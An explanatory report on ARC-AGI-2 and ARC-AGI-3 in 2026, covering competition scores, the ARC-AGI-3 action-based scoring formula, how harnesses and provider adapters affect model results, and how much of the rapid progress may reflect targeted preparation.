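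Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a small model is unlikely to reason well about much else, so training specifically for these puzzles seems to be enough to earn a good part of the score.

In that competition, four teams passed the 85% goal on the private set. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The programs had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open model each wrote and tested programs for transforming the grids, and another agent examined their solutions and revised the answers. Writing a program and checking it against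 examples is useful for many other tasks, so the rise shouldn't be treated entirely as practice for one test.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64×64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find both by trying things out, then finish a series of increasingly difficult levels. The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

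level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human action count comes from a fairly efficient player among ten people who tried the game. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the human count earns a little extra credit, and later levels count for more.

The foundation also changed how the public and private tasks relate. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are deliberately harder and use mostly different mechanics. The designers also checked that no two games were too similar. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

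An early experiment suggested that this would work against narrow preparation. Researchers designed a harness, the software that connects a model to a game, around three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. These are two selected examples, but they show how much a strategy can depend on the game.

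At release, Opus 4.6 had the best score on the official leaderboard, 0.5%. In a game with five levels, a model would get this score by finishing only the first level and taking about 3.7 times as many actions as the human player to do it. The scores had changed a lot by December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
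| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the others. The standard harness lets a model keep notes between moves. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither setting contains advice about the games, and both should help with any long task, so they are much more general than a harness built around three games. However, the two settings mean that Astra's 100% isn't comparable with Fable's 81.2%.

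It is harder to say how much of the rise from 0.5% came from preparation for this type of game. The foundation intends its official leaderboard for models without special preparation, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and developers had months to generate similar games. Systems built for the competition also did well on private games, where the winner scored 72.56%. Frieder's entry had its agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and save what they learned in files. The private games' different mechanics clearly didn't stop teams from preparing, but we can't tell how much the preparation added without scores for the same open models on their own.

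Much of the improvement is probably real. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve with strategies memorised from other games. The organisers also point out that models made large advances in mathematics in the same year, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. A good further test would be to have another studio design games with a different look and different controls, then see whether the same models still outperform people.

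Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 was beaten in 21 months. GPT-6 Astra, with its provider's adapter, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the games came out. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. New seeds take almost no work, but for ARC-AGI-3 the foundation had to set up its own game studio and have ten people try every game.
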